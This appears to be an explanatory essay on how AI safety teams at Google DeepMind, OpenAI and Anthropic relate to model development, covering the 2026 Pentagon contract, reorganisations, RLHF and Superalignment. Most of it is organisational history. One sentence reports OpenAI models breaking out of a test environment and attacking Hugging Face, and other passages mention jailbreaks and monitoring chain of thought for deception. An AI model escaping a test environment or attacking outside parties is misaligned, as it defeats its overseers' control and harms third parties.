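Shah named training data, tests and monitors as kinds of work that are easier for the company to adopt. He would probably want to use a data set that improved one safety measure without worsening three other obvious measures, provided it solved a real problem. Even then, developers sometimes have to leave new data out because it makes a model worse at something unrelated. A safety check that runs after Gemini has written its answer is hard to adopt if it keeps the user waiting. Methods that combine a model's internals with the software around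 it are harder still, because they involve so many teams.

Because of these difficulties, the AGI safety team needed implementers. Shah said it wanted more software engineering relative to machine-learning research, though it still valued both.

Shah thought that people who worry about AI would do better to treat a company such as Google DeepMind as apathetic than as an adversary, which is how they often see AI developers. He did not mean "apathetic" quite literally, since he believed that the company cared about safety and had paid for a safety team for years without having to. But its staff are busy, and most safety proposals would disrupt something else. He therefore thought that people were more likely to succeed by working out exactly what the company should do and showing that it wouldn't harm the product than by looking for ways to force the company to act.

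Shah's account of jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training, fits this description. Outside researchers used to cite jailbreaks as proof that companies could not control their models. According to Shah, Google DeepMind had not tried to prevent jailbreaks, because it did not think its models were capable enough to be seriously dangerous if misused. Once the models improved, the company started trying and became keen to use outside research on the problem.

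The probes also fit his description, since an apathetic company would accept a cheap measure that someone had already made to work, while an adversarial one might resist even that. Apathy and hostility are harder to tell apart when safety conflicts with something the company wants. In the same interview, Shah said that launch schedules create pressure to keep safety tests quick, and that his team could ask for more time, but not an unlimited amount. This is a conflict of interest even if nobody is hostile, and a well-prepared proposal will not always resolve it. Shah also sees the company from the inside and has good reason to stay on friendly terms with his colleagues. His description is probably right about most day-to-day decisions, and least reliable for the rare ones in which safety would require Google to give up a great deal.

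### The framework grows beyond the team

The Frontier Safety Framework also brought the AGI safety team's work closer to the product. Version 2, published in early 2025, was much clearer about the security and deployment safeguards Google DeepMind expected at each level of dangerous capability. It was also the first such policy at any company to include a section on misalignment. Version 3, from September 2025, added harmful manipulation as an area of risk. Version 3.1 introduced "tracked capability levels", which carry lighter obligations, for less severe risks.

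When the first version appeared, the AGI safety team did much of the work. By July 2026, Shah and Farquhar wrote, the work had spread to a huge number of teams across Google. For example, one partner team tests whether Gemini can manipulate people, and another studies its ability to help with cyberattacks. The AGI safety team still assesses severe risks with these groups, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro, but it is less central to developing safeguards.

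Getting this far took a lot of persuasion. Shah noted in February 2025 that approval from Hassabis and Legg was not enough to publish a Google-wide policy, and that the team had to consult many others first. He took their cooperation as a sign that they cared about AGI safety. Shah and Farquhar also credit the framework with getting Google to start on safeguards, such as the probes, well before it needed them. If they are right, the policy mainly affected priorities, by giving busy engineers a reason to begin a difficult change before the danger was urgent.

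### Whether work on the product makes drift likelier

Working on Gemini probably makes drift more likely, because it gives safety researchers the experience needed to lead a flagship model. Shah told 80,000 Hours that alignment research looks much like capabilities research, though he said the differences were still fairly large and would shrink over time. He was explaining why AI that speeds up one should also speed up the other, not discussing careers. But if the work is becoming more alike, the skills of the people who do it are too.

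The effect should vary within the team. Someone who builds probes learns to monitor a model, which is a different skill from training one. Members of Deep Alignment choose training examples, fine-tune Gemini, and look for abilities they have damaged, as Gemini's post-training staff do. The team's job advertisement lists experience of training large models among its preferred qualifications, so some recruits will already have much of the background they would need to move to post-training. They will also work near people who can offer them such a move. Dragan, who was Shah's manager at the time of the interview, was also co-leading Gemini's post-training.

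Some of the separation remains. The AGI safety team has its own leader and purpose, and other people are responsible for releasing Gemini. Farquhar and Shah still look for recruits who want to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and describe the team's role mainly as providing evidence and better techniques. Many of the new implementers may be software engineers who don't want to lead a model's development. It is also too early to tell how the change will affect careers.

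The team's reasoning may matter as much as the skills. If a near-future Gemini model could drive the research that leads to much more powerful AI, few jobs would be more important for safety than deciding how to train it. A researcher who joined the team because of that possibility could take such a job without changing their beliefs. Legg similarly thought that making AGI safe required working on AGI.

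## 2026: new leadership, the Pentagon contract and the responsibility team's move

By mid-2026 the AGI safety team was working more closely with Gemini's developers than ever before, but its members had much less say in what Google's executives did with the finished model and the laboratory. In April Google gave the US military broad rights to use Gemini. In August it replaced the head of Google DeepMind, and in September it moved the AI responsibility team to another part of the company.

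### The Pentagon contract

Google's agreement with the Pentagon allows the US military to use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon made similar deals. Anthropic had refused to give up its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk and ordering the military to stop using its products. Google therefore had some idea of what could happen if it refused.

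Google had ruled out some of this work in its 2018 AI Principles, promising not to pursue AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote.

Alex Turner, a researcher on the AGI safety team, resigned over the new contract. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) quotes a press report that the two sides agreed Gemini is not meant for mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human control. Under the reported terms, however, Google has no right to veto lawful operations and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

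### What Turner tried

Turner's campaign started with Google's sales to the Department of Homeland Security. In January 2026, after the department's officers shot and killed two people, he learned that Google sold cloud services to its agencies. He emailed Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google's cloud business to ask them to end the sales, and got no reply. When the Pentagon began pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models, he made that demand his main concern.

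Turner doubted that Google would care if a hundred research engineers quit. He thought AI teams depend on a few people who are very hard to replace, so he chose to approach one of them, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-lead of Gemini. Dean had publicly criticised the immigration authorities, and in 2018 had signed a pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, which Hassabis and Legg also signed. In late February Turner wrote a petition asking Dean to do everything he could to stop a deal that crossed certain red lines, and about 250 colleagues signed within a day or two.

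In March Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. Turner had approached him about it and had also brought in 8 of the 18 signatories from Google DeepMind. The New York Times reported that the brief added to the doubts of some officials, who feared Google might sign a contract and later back out, as it had in 2018. The campaign's clearest effect was to make the Pentagon warier of Google, which doesn't show that it changed how Google's executives viewed working with the Pentagon.

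Turner also took holiday to write a 25-page proposal for the terms Google should offer. Under its terms, military and police customers could not use Google's AI to select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each attack, except to defend against incoming weapons. They also could not use it to turn bulk data into profiles of people who were not already specific subjects of an investigation.

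The chief scientist would appoint seven senior staff, two of them from the cloud business, to oversee these limits. They could only advise, and could delay a contract by at most ten days. If executives overruled them, however, everyone at the company who worked on AI would be told in a yearly report. The AGI safety team's role in launches was already advisory, so the main change Turner wanted was a consequence for ignoring the advice.

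At a lunch on 17 March, Turner suggested that Dean lead the review group, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. One of them referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said he would not hear back for months. The press reported the signed contract on 27 April, before anyone had given him an assessment. Google never announced the contract to its staff, according to Turner, who had just joined about 600 other employees in asking Pichai to refuse classified work.

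He resigned in June. In February, when he realised that Google would probably sign, he had started to think about leaving. He said that once Google signed, he could no longer work.

Nobody outside Google can check Turner's account of his private conversations, and he tells readers to give it less weight for that reason. Public evidence supports the outline, since the press reported the petition and the contract, and Dean's signature is on the brief, but it doesn't show what Dean said to Pichai. Turner infers that Dean never threatened to quit, because he thinks such a threat would have won at least one binding condition. This inference is shaky, since Pichai may have feared government retaliation more than losing Dean. Turner acknowledges that the policy staff may have had a legitimate reason for their silence.

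### Google's defence

Managers reassured employees that Google was giving the military "API access" to its commercial models on industry-standard terms, and called this a responsible way to support national security. API access lets a customer send requests to a model and get answers without having the model's weights.

Hassabis defended the company's military work in an interview. He said the world had become more dangerous, that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted, and that Google therefore needed to work with governments. He also said the company's principles had not changed, because the basic test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm.

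His description of the test may be accurate, but Google had deleted the 2018 principles' list of things it would not do. Turner also objects that Google has to know roughly what a customer will do to weigh benefits against harms, and that a contract for any lawful purpose on a classified network gives it little way of finding out. Google could still judge military use as a whole, but this is a much looser test than reviewing each project.

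Google did turn down a military project that year. On 11 February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, although its entry had been among the successful ones. The company said it lacked resources, but records seen by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Turner gives Google credit for withdrawing. Unlike Turner, who had no formal part in the Pentagon contract, the reviewers had a formal part in this decision. The drone project was also obviously about weapons, while the contract did not commit Google to any particular weapon.

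### Influence over contracts and influence over training

Turner's failure is weak evidence about whether the AGI safety team can change how Gemini is trained. He acted as a concerned employee, and his job didn't involve selling AI to governments. A few weeks before his attempt, his colleagues had published their work on the probes in Gemini, which take little compute and address a danger Google already wanted to reduce. If Google had refused the Pentagon, it would have lost a customer and might have been treated as Anthropic was.

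The two kinds of influence overlap where a contract affects safety measures. Turner expects that any serious argument for a future Gemini's safety will depend on people monitoring its chain of thought for signs of deception. He guesses that the military runs Gemini on servers inside its own network, cut off from Google. If so, Google's staff could not do this monitoring, and the military would need trained people of its own. The government also has the right to ask for changes to filters. As a result, the AGI safety team could get a good safeguard into the public Gemini without knowing whether it works in the version with access to military systems.

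Turner's choice of Dean supports part of the case against separation. Turner, a safety researcher who wanted to stop the deal, thought his best plan was to recruit someone Google needed to build Gemini. But the contract still had no binding limits, even though the chief scientist and the head of the laboratory had both signed the weapons pledge. Either they did not press hard for such limits or they pressed and failed to get them. In either case, a few more safety researchers in senior Gemini posts probably would not have changed the result.

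In May another group of staff in DeepMind's London office began a campaign for union recognition, which Nolan describes as the first formal attempt at a leading AI laboratory. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. In August the two sides were still arguing over which employees the union would represent.

### Kavukcuoglu takes over from Hassabis

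On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up daily control of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and continued to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery business. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president. He reports to Pichai and leads Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis would keep advising Kavukcuoglu and work with Pichai on AGI strategy. Their memos do not mention the safety teams.

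Dean's departure became public the same day. He and three other senior Google researchers founded Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. One of the three was Oriol Vinyals, according to Fortune (2026), so Dean and Vinyals, the two overall technical leads named in the first Gemini report, had both left. Noam Shazeer, a later co-lead, had moved to OpenAI in June. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg story, described Kavukcuoglu as the only Gemini co-lead still at the company.

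Many DeepMind staff saw the change as a loss of independence. Three engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. They thought losing a chief executive without a replacement meant Google was absorbing the laboratory. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend", and said many colleagues were upset at "losing some of the separation from Alphabet". Another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time.

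A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting to California. The spokesperson said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Google may well keep its promise of research autonomy, which means that scientists can choose what to study. The engineers complained mainly about who can overrule the laboratory. The formal change in that respect is small, because Pichai could overrule Hassabis too. The practical change had started earlier. Bloomberg reported that oversight of Gemini had gradually passed to Kavukcuoglu, and in June Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said it was Kavukcuoglu who organised the groups and got them to deliver.

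The informal change may be larger. After DeepMind's early bid for independence failed, Hassabis came to rely on personal trust. In a passage from Mallaby's biography that Turner quotes, Hassabis doubts that even a formal board would act well in a crisis. He thought it was better to earn the trust of Google's leaders and take part in the discussion when a safety question came up. Turner replies that a person in that position faces the same pressures as a board, with less openness about what happens. Because the trust was personal, Hassabis also could not pass it on to the safety staff when he gave up the job. He still advises Pichai, though, and may have more time for safety questions than he did while running the laboratory.

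Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed, but that his primary focus was Gemini's development plan. In the memo, which Axios quoted, he asked for "absolute intention and velocity". Google was months late with Gemini 3.5 Pro, its most powerful model of that generation, and three engineers blamed the delay on a failure to prioritize coding. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) noted that Google did not connect the change of leadership to delays. Even so, anyone who wanted to delay a launch for safety reasons would have had to persuade a new head whom Google expected to speed things up.

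This conflict of interest was not new, since Hassabis had promised faster progress in 2023. The change could even help the AGI safety team, which now wants to get its methods into Gemini. The head of the laboratory knows Gemini's development best, and if he likes a technique, he can tell the people who would install it.

Some outsiders suspected that the Pentagon contract had contributed to the changes, but the evidence is thin. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, suggested the connection to The Verge. Hassabis, however, had publicly defended working with governments. Dean said he and his co-founders wanted the freedom of a start-up. Turner, who would have welcomed a resignation on principle, found no public sign that the contract was the reason.

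### The responsibility team leaves the laboratory

In late August, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was about to move the AI responsibility team, about 90 people, from Google DeepMind to its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The transfer was part of a wider reorganisation in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Despite the headline's wording, the team is neither Shah's AGI safety team nor Gemini Safety.

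The responsibility team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also studies how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (Drecksler, 2026) summarises Woo's report, which drew on an internal email. A fuller summary, Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, gives the staff's objections. They feared that their research would become less independent, and that they would have less access to the work of Gemini's developers and so might not know which questions to ask. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in Google DeepMind, but the company refused.

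Google replied that many teams across the company work on safety, and that bringing its responsibility teams "closer together" would help them inform the safety of its models and products. This argument has some merit, because the responsibility team would join colleagues who do related work. The Trust and Safety division was already part of global affairs in early 2024, as WIRED reported when most of the Responsible Innovation group moved there. But in 2024 Pichai had moved responsibility staff into Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the models, and Google did not explain why closeness to other responsibility staff had become more important.

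Testers should be independent of a model's developers, who have reasons to want a good result, and moving them to global affairs could help with that. But they should also be independent of people who would find a bad result embarrassing, and here the move looks harmful. Global affairs staff have to convince governments that Google's products are trustworthy. If a tester finds that a new Gemini gives useful help with a biological weapon, the tester's managers may soon have to explain that finding to a regulator. They might handle it well, but they have a motive to narrow the finding, delay it or make it sound less alarming.

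How much the team's management changed depends on whom it reported to before the move. Stanford's profile *Tom Lue* describes Lue as Google DeepMind's vice president of frontier AI global affairs, in charge of its legal, public policy, and "frontier AI safety & governance" teams. If the responsibility team was among them, it already had a manager who dealt with public policy, and the move would have taken it out of the laboratory more than it brought it closer to lobbying.

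The objection about access is simpler. A tester needs early versions of a model, some knowledge of how the developers trained it, and enough time for the developers to act on the results. An outside division can get all of this if Google requires the developers to supply it. It is harder to replace informal knowledge, such as hearing from a colleague that the next model will be able to do something nobody has tested for. DIGITIMES reports that employees worried specifically about spotting risks and cybersecurity threats in new models.

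### Distance inside the laboratory and outside it

The AGI safety team's earlier separation was only from product work, and the team was still part of the laboratory. Its members didn't train Gemini, but they could study the company's best models and talk to the developers. When they decided to work on Gemini itself, they didn't need to change divisions.

The responsibility team has nearly the opposite arrangement. Its work is about the products Google is selling now, but its managers are outside the laboratory that builds them. Distance is a bigger problem for this team because its testers need to know about a new ability before launch, not a month later. A researcher who studies how to supervise superhuman AI can work for a year without knowing what is in the next Gemini, and may think more clearly as a result.

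The older arrangement had drawbacks, but it also had possible benefits, such as time for long-term research and a lower risk that safety researchers would drift into model development. Moving the testers out gives no comparable benefit. The responsibility team was unlikely to drift that way, because testing models and studying their users gives people little practice in training them. The move will probably improve coordination with Trust and Safety, but it is hard to see why that required refusing the people who asked to stay.

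The transfer could also weaken the AGI safety team indirectly. By July 2026 that team relied on many other groups to carry out the Frontier Safety Framework, and two of the framework's original thresholds concern biological weapons. If the people who test for that risk see new models later or know less about them, the framework's warnings will be less reliable, however good the AGI safety team's own research is.

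### The teams that stayed, and events since September

Reports of the transfer say that some research teams stayed in Google DeepMind but do not name them. The AGI safety team and Gemini Safety were almost certainly among them, since the reports mention only the responsibility team leaving, and the other two work directly on alignment research and on training Gemini. Shah, who leads the AGI safety team, reported to Anca Dragan in December 2025, and Google has not announced a new manager for the team since. If Shah still reports to Dragan, the team's objections go first to Dragan, who helps run Gemini, then to Kavukcuoglu, and then to Pichai.

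On 16 September Google launched the DeepMind Institute, a forum for its own researchers and outsiders to address large questions about AGI. It aims to make complicated academic research accessible to the public (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). The institute may give safety researchers a bigger audience, but that doesn't replace early access to a model, and the launch gave them no new power over releases or contracts.

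In November, staff in London complained about how little they could say in public, and *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported their growing frustration with legally binding restrictions. Such restrictions distort what outsiders can learn about how much influence safety researchers have. Turner avoided journalists during his campaign and published his account after he left. A researcher who had quietly talked an executive out of a bad contract would probably still be working at Google, and would have much less freedom to describe it.

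## The same years at OpenAI and Anthropic

DeepMind's safety researchers mostly studied and tested models that other people built. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei went from leading a tiny safety team in 2017 to directing GPT-3, the largest language model of its time, in 2020. He and several others who had built it then founded Anthropic, where some executives oversee both model development and safety. OpenAI later created a separate team for the dangers of superintelligence, an arrangement closer to DeepMind's, and closed it within a year.

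### From a safety team to GPT-3

The agents in the 2017 experiments on human preferences had no language, so people could not teach them to answer a question honestly. That gave safety researchers a reason to want better language models. In 2019 OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* applied the method to a language model, GPT-2. Its eight authors included Amodei, Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Geoffrey Irving. Irving later led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team.

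Amodei had also helped to produce GPT-2. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained it to predict text from millions of web pages and found that it learned other skills too. When they asked it questions about a document, its answers scored 55 out of 100 for overlap with the correct ones. That matched or beat three of the four systems they compared it with, without using the test's roughly 127,000 training examples. Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, come last in the author list, where papers in this field usually put the senior researchers, but the list doesn't show what either of them did.

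OpenAI was concerned about misuse of GPT-2, so it published only a small version in February 2019 and waited until November to publish the full model. Amodei co-wrote the announcement. Some researchers thought the danger was exaggerated and the delay was a publicity stunt, but GPT-2 is an early case of people with safety motives helping to run a model's development and delaying its release.

Amodei's part in GPT-3 is much better documented. According to the contributions listed in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), he "designed and led the research". He also helped build the models and their training software, ran pre-training experiments, worked on the tests and helped write the paper. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

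Others moved between safety research and model development. Brown, who had worked on the 2017 preferences method, helped build GPT-3 and ran pre-training experiments with Amodei, Ben Mann and Nick Ryder. Daniel Ziegler and Jeffrey Wu, who had worked on the 2019 preferences study, also helped build GPT-3. Irving did similar work on Gopher at DeepMind, but OpenAI also sold access to GPT-3, starting in 2020.

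Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish supplied the prediction that a giant model would keep improving, and used it to decide how large to make the model and how much data to give it. They had measured how a model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text, depends on its size. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), they and their colleagues found that when data and computing power are not the limit, the loss falls roughly as

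loss ∝ *N*^−0.076

where *N* is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger therefore has a loss about 16 percent lower. The gain is modest, but it was regular over a very wide range of sizes, so OpenAI could estimate what a huge model would achieve before paying for it.

Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy work, ran the analysis of GPT-3's ethical impacts, including fairness and social effects. He advised Amanda Askell and Sandhini Agarwal, among others. Their role was closer to that of DeepMind's safety researchers, since they assessed a model that others had designed.

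Amodei had moved away from safety work, since his first job at OpenAI was to lead its safety team, but not everyone in this group had. Kaplan was a physicist who joined in 2019, and his best-known work there was on scaling from the start. He may have cared a great deal about safety even if OpenAI never hired him to work on it.

### How a safety method trained the product

Amodei, Kaplan, Brown and others left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Jan Leike joined from DeepMind in 2021 to lead alignment, and his team soon changed OpenAI's products more than any DeepMind safety team had changed Google's.

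GPT-3 had only learned to continue text, so a request for a poem might produce a list of similar requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how the alignment team fixed this. They hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to thousands of requests, and the model learned to imitate them.
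2. They ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning trained the first model to write answers that the reward model would score highly.

In the third step, the model could slide into strange answers that scored well, a problem Leike had already met at DeepMind. The team therefore subtracted a penalty from each score:

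adjusted score = *r* − *β* × log(*p*_new / *p*_old)

Here *r* is the reward model's score for an answer, *p*_new is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, and *p*_old is the probability it gave after the first step. The penalty grows if the model starts to give high probability to answers that were very unlikely after the first step. *β* controls how heavily the penalty is weighted.

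OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85 percent of the time. The extra training took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to pre-train GPT-3.

InstructGPT was better at following instructions than at being safe. When the researchers asked it for respectful answers, it wrote less toxic text than GPT-3, but when they asked for toxic text, it wrote more than GPT-3 did. The contractors had mostly rewarded helpfulness during training, which probably explains why the model followed both kinds of request more closely. It also still made up facts.

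OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its paying customers in January 2022, and ten months later it released ChatGPT, which it had trained in nearly the same way. Unlike the team behind Sparrow, OpenAI's alignment team had customers, and most of the requests it used for training came from people using the company's models. The work solved a commercial problem as well as a research one, so nobody had to persuade a product team to adopt it.

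The alignment team gained this influence without taking over the flagship model, and Leike did not go on to direct OpenAI's pre-training or general model development. He and his colleagues worked close to a product and changed how the company trained it, but they remained a safety team. Safety researchers can therefore gain a lot of influence without drifting away from safety work, at least when their method improves a product. Leike's next team worked on problems that were much less useful for improving the product.

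### Superalignment, a separate team inside OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by Leike and Sutskever, and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI far more intelligent than themselves. Leike's earlier group had trained models with human feedback, trained models to help people judge other models' work, and planned to have AI do alignment research. Most of that group joined the new team, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

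Superalignment met all three conditions for separation: it had its own leaders, it had its own research topics, and other people were responsible for ChatGPT. Its best-known experiment, published in December 2023, studied what might happen when people supervise a system more capable than they are. A small model of about GPT-2's ability stood in for the people. The researchers used it to label examples, which it did with some mistakes, and then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels. When they used a technique that favored GPT-4's own confident answers over the labels, GPT-4 performed at roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. That was well above its supervisor but below what it could do with correct labels. The result was of little use to the people preparing the next release of ChatGPT.

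To protect work of this kind, OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured up to that date, spread over four years. Leike said publicly that this was not a small amount, though it could become a small share of OpenAI's supply, which was growing fast. If the supply grew from 100 units to 400, the team's 20 units would be only 5 percent of it. The announcement also set no amount for the first year, so managers could fall far behind and still say that the four years were not over.

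About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised allocation. Anonymous sources close to a team are likely to take its side in a dispute over resources, but Leike made a similar complaint under his own name when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power, and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". A person familiar with the situation told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Daily Maverick (2024), that Sutskever's departure that week was the last straw for Leike after a series of disagreements with the company.

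OpenAI closed the team the same week and spread its work across other research groups. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. A few days later, at a summit on AI safety in Seoul, OpenAI said that its safety work had always happened across the company and that it built safety measures into development from the outset. That is an argument for integration, but it does not address Leike's complaint about computing power, because a company can move researchers into other teams and still give their projects too little computing power.

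The end of Superalignment is the best example of what can go wrong with separation. A team that does not help with the next release has to compete for resources with teams that do, and its work is easy to postpone. Leike's earlier group had not needed a promise of resources, because customers wanted what it made.

Separation was not the only cause of Superalignment's collapse, though. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team was also separate from product work, and it grew by more than a third in the months when Superalignment was falling apart. Google had far more money and made its own chips. OpenAI's team had also lost the protection of its senior supporter, Sutskever. He had clashed with Altman over how fast to develop AI, and in November 2023 he voted with other directors to dismiss Altman. Altman was back within days, and Sutskever never regained his standing. A separate team that relies on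 one senior supporter can suddenly lose its influence because of a dispute that has little to do with the quality of its research.

Leike moved to Anthropic later in May 2024 and became a co-leader of its Alignment Science team. He had now worked on safety at three rival companies in eight years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI that April, told Fortune in August that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety there remained. He thought the others had given up individually, without coordinating. His figures are estimates and depend on whose work he counted.

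### OpenAI spreads its safety work across the company

OpenAI broke up more of its specialist teams over the next two years:

| Team | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI much more capable than people | Closed in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Studying whether OpenAI and society were prepared for AGI | Closed in October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's aim of benefiting humanity | Closed in early 2026 |
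| Preparedness | Testing models for catastrophic dangers and planning safeguards | Split up in July 2026, according to the Financial Times, which OpenAI disputes |

These teams did different things, and closing one did not always end its work. Fortune reported that when Miles Brundage announced the closure of AGI Readiness, which he led, he said its staff would move to other teams. All seven Mission Alignment employees moved elsewhere in the company, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist, then left in July 2026.

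While it was breaking up teams, OpenAI gave its board more formal power over releases. In September 2024 it announced that it would set clear criteria for launching a model, which the board's Safety and Security Committee would approve. The committee can also delay a major release until the company has dealt with its safety concerns, according to OpenAI's update for the Paris summit (OpenAI, 2025). Formally, this is stronger than the AGI safety team's advisory role at Google DeepMind. But the power to delay helps only if the staff who test a model have time to find problems and tell the directors before the launch date. Before the committee existed, OpenAI's employees had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, according to Fortune's sources.

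The Preparedness team was supposed to find such problems. OpenAI set it up in late 2023 to deal with cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomous models, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The newsletter Obsolete reported that in 2025 the team's head moved to other work and OpenAI put the governance of these risks under an internal Safety Advisory Group. By then John Schulman, a co-founder who had taken over alignment work after Leike, had followed him to Anthropic, and Lilian Weng, who led safety, had also left OpenAI.

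OpenAI joined safety and research more closely in July 2026. Chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Glaese appears to be the Amelia Glaese who worked on Sparrow and the first Gemini. Johannes Heidecke, Weng's successor as head of safety systems, decided to leave, and Saachi Jain took over on an interim basis under Glaese. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

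In the memo, which WIRED obtained, Chen gave a practical reason: OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them faster, which made safety work harder than ever to coordinate. Chen told the magazine that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This argument has merit, because fixing a flaw reported during training may take only different data, whereas fixing one reported a week before release would mean missing a deadline.

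Glaese has to consider both research progress and safety, as Anca Dragan does at Google DeepMind. When the two conflict, someone in that position can settle the disagreement quickly, but may do so before anyone more senior hears about it. At OpenAI, the board's committee could be a check on this if Jain's staff can bring it concerns that their own managers don't share.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report for The Next Web and added the company's denial. A spokesperson said the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain. Both accounts have separate people leading work on separate dangers, but they disagree about whether this still amounts to a team.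 Constantin was concerned that no single group could see all the risks together any more, and OpenAI's answer is that Jain can. How well that works depends on how much attention Jain can give it alongside the rest of the job.

The timing made the change look worse. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agarwal, who had worked on the ethics of GPT-3 and later led safety teams, left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Several business executives also left in this period, as OpenAI prepared to go public, so the departures don't prove a quarrel over safety. But they meant that the people joining safety to research were mostly new to leading safety work.

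### Anthropic's founders lead both sides

Anthropic's founders were already working on both safety and model development, so the company did not have to bring the two together. Amodei, who had directed GPT-3, is chief executive, and Kaplan is chief science officer. McCandlish was chief technology officer until October 2025, when he became chief architect and continued to work on large-scale training. Brown took charge of computing resources, and Clark took charge of policy. The Information's chart of 64 powerful people at Anthropic includes former OpenAI staff in several departments.

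Chris Olah, another founder and a co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", leads interpretability research, so founding a company that builds large models did not require every founder to build them.

Kaplan's second job shows how closely Anthropic combines safety work with model development. He has been its Responsible Scaling Officer since October 2024, overseeing safety assessments before each model release, according to Neuronfeed's *Jared Kaplan*, an entry in a directory of people in AI. The post is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to Google's Frontier Safety Framework. McCandlish held it before him. Both were responsible for judging whether the company had done enough to release a model safely while holding senior posts in model development.

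Kaplan is a founder who thoroughly understands how large models improve. Unlike Rohin Shah at Google DeepMind, he has direct access to the chief executive. He also has a personal stake in the result, since a delay would hold up work he helps lead. A safety officer with less power would have less to lose by saying no, but others might find it much easier to ignore the answer.

Anthropic's main protection against its own executives is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members come from outside the company and elect directors to its board. This gives them influence over who runs Anthropic but does not involve them in each training decision, where a founder's opinion probably counts for most.

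### Alignment researchers and the training of Claude

Anthropic's alignment researchers help train Claude, its flagship model. According to Anthropic's *Alignment*, they develop methods, data sets and training environments (tasks in which a model practises and receives a score) to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless. They also work on the character Claude should have and test how it behaves in a wide range of situations.

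Google DeepMind divides this work between Gemini Safety and the AGI safety team. At Anthropic, alignment researchers who find that some training data causes bad behaviour work in the same department as the people whose job is to change such data.

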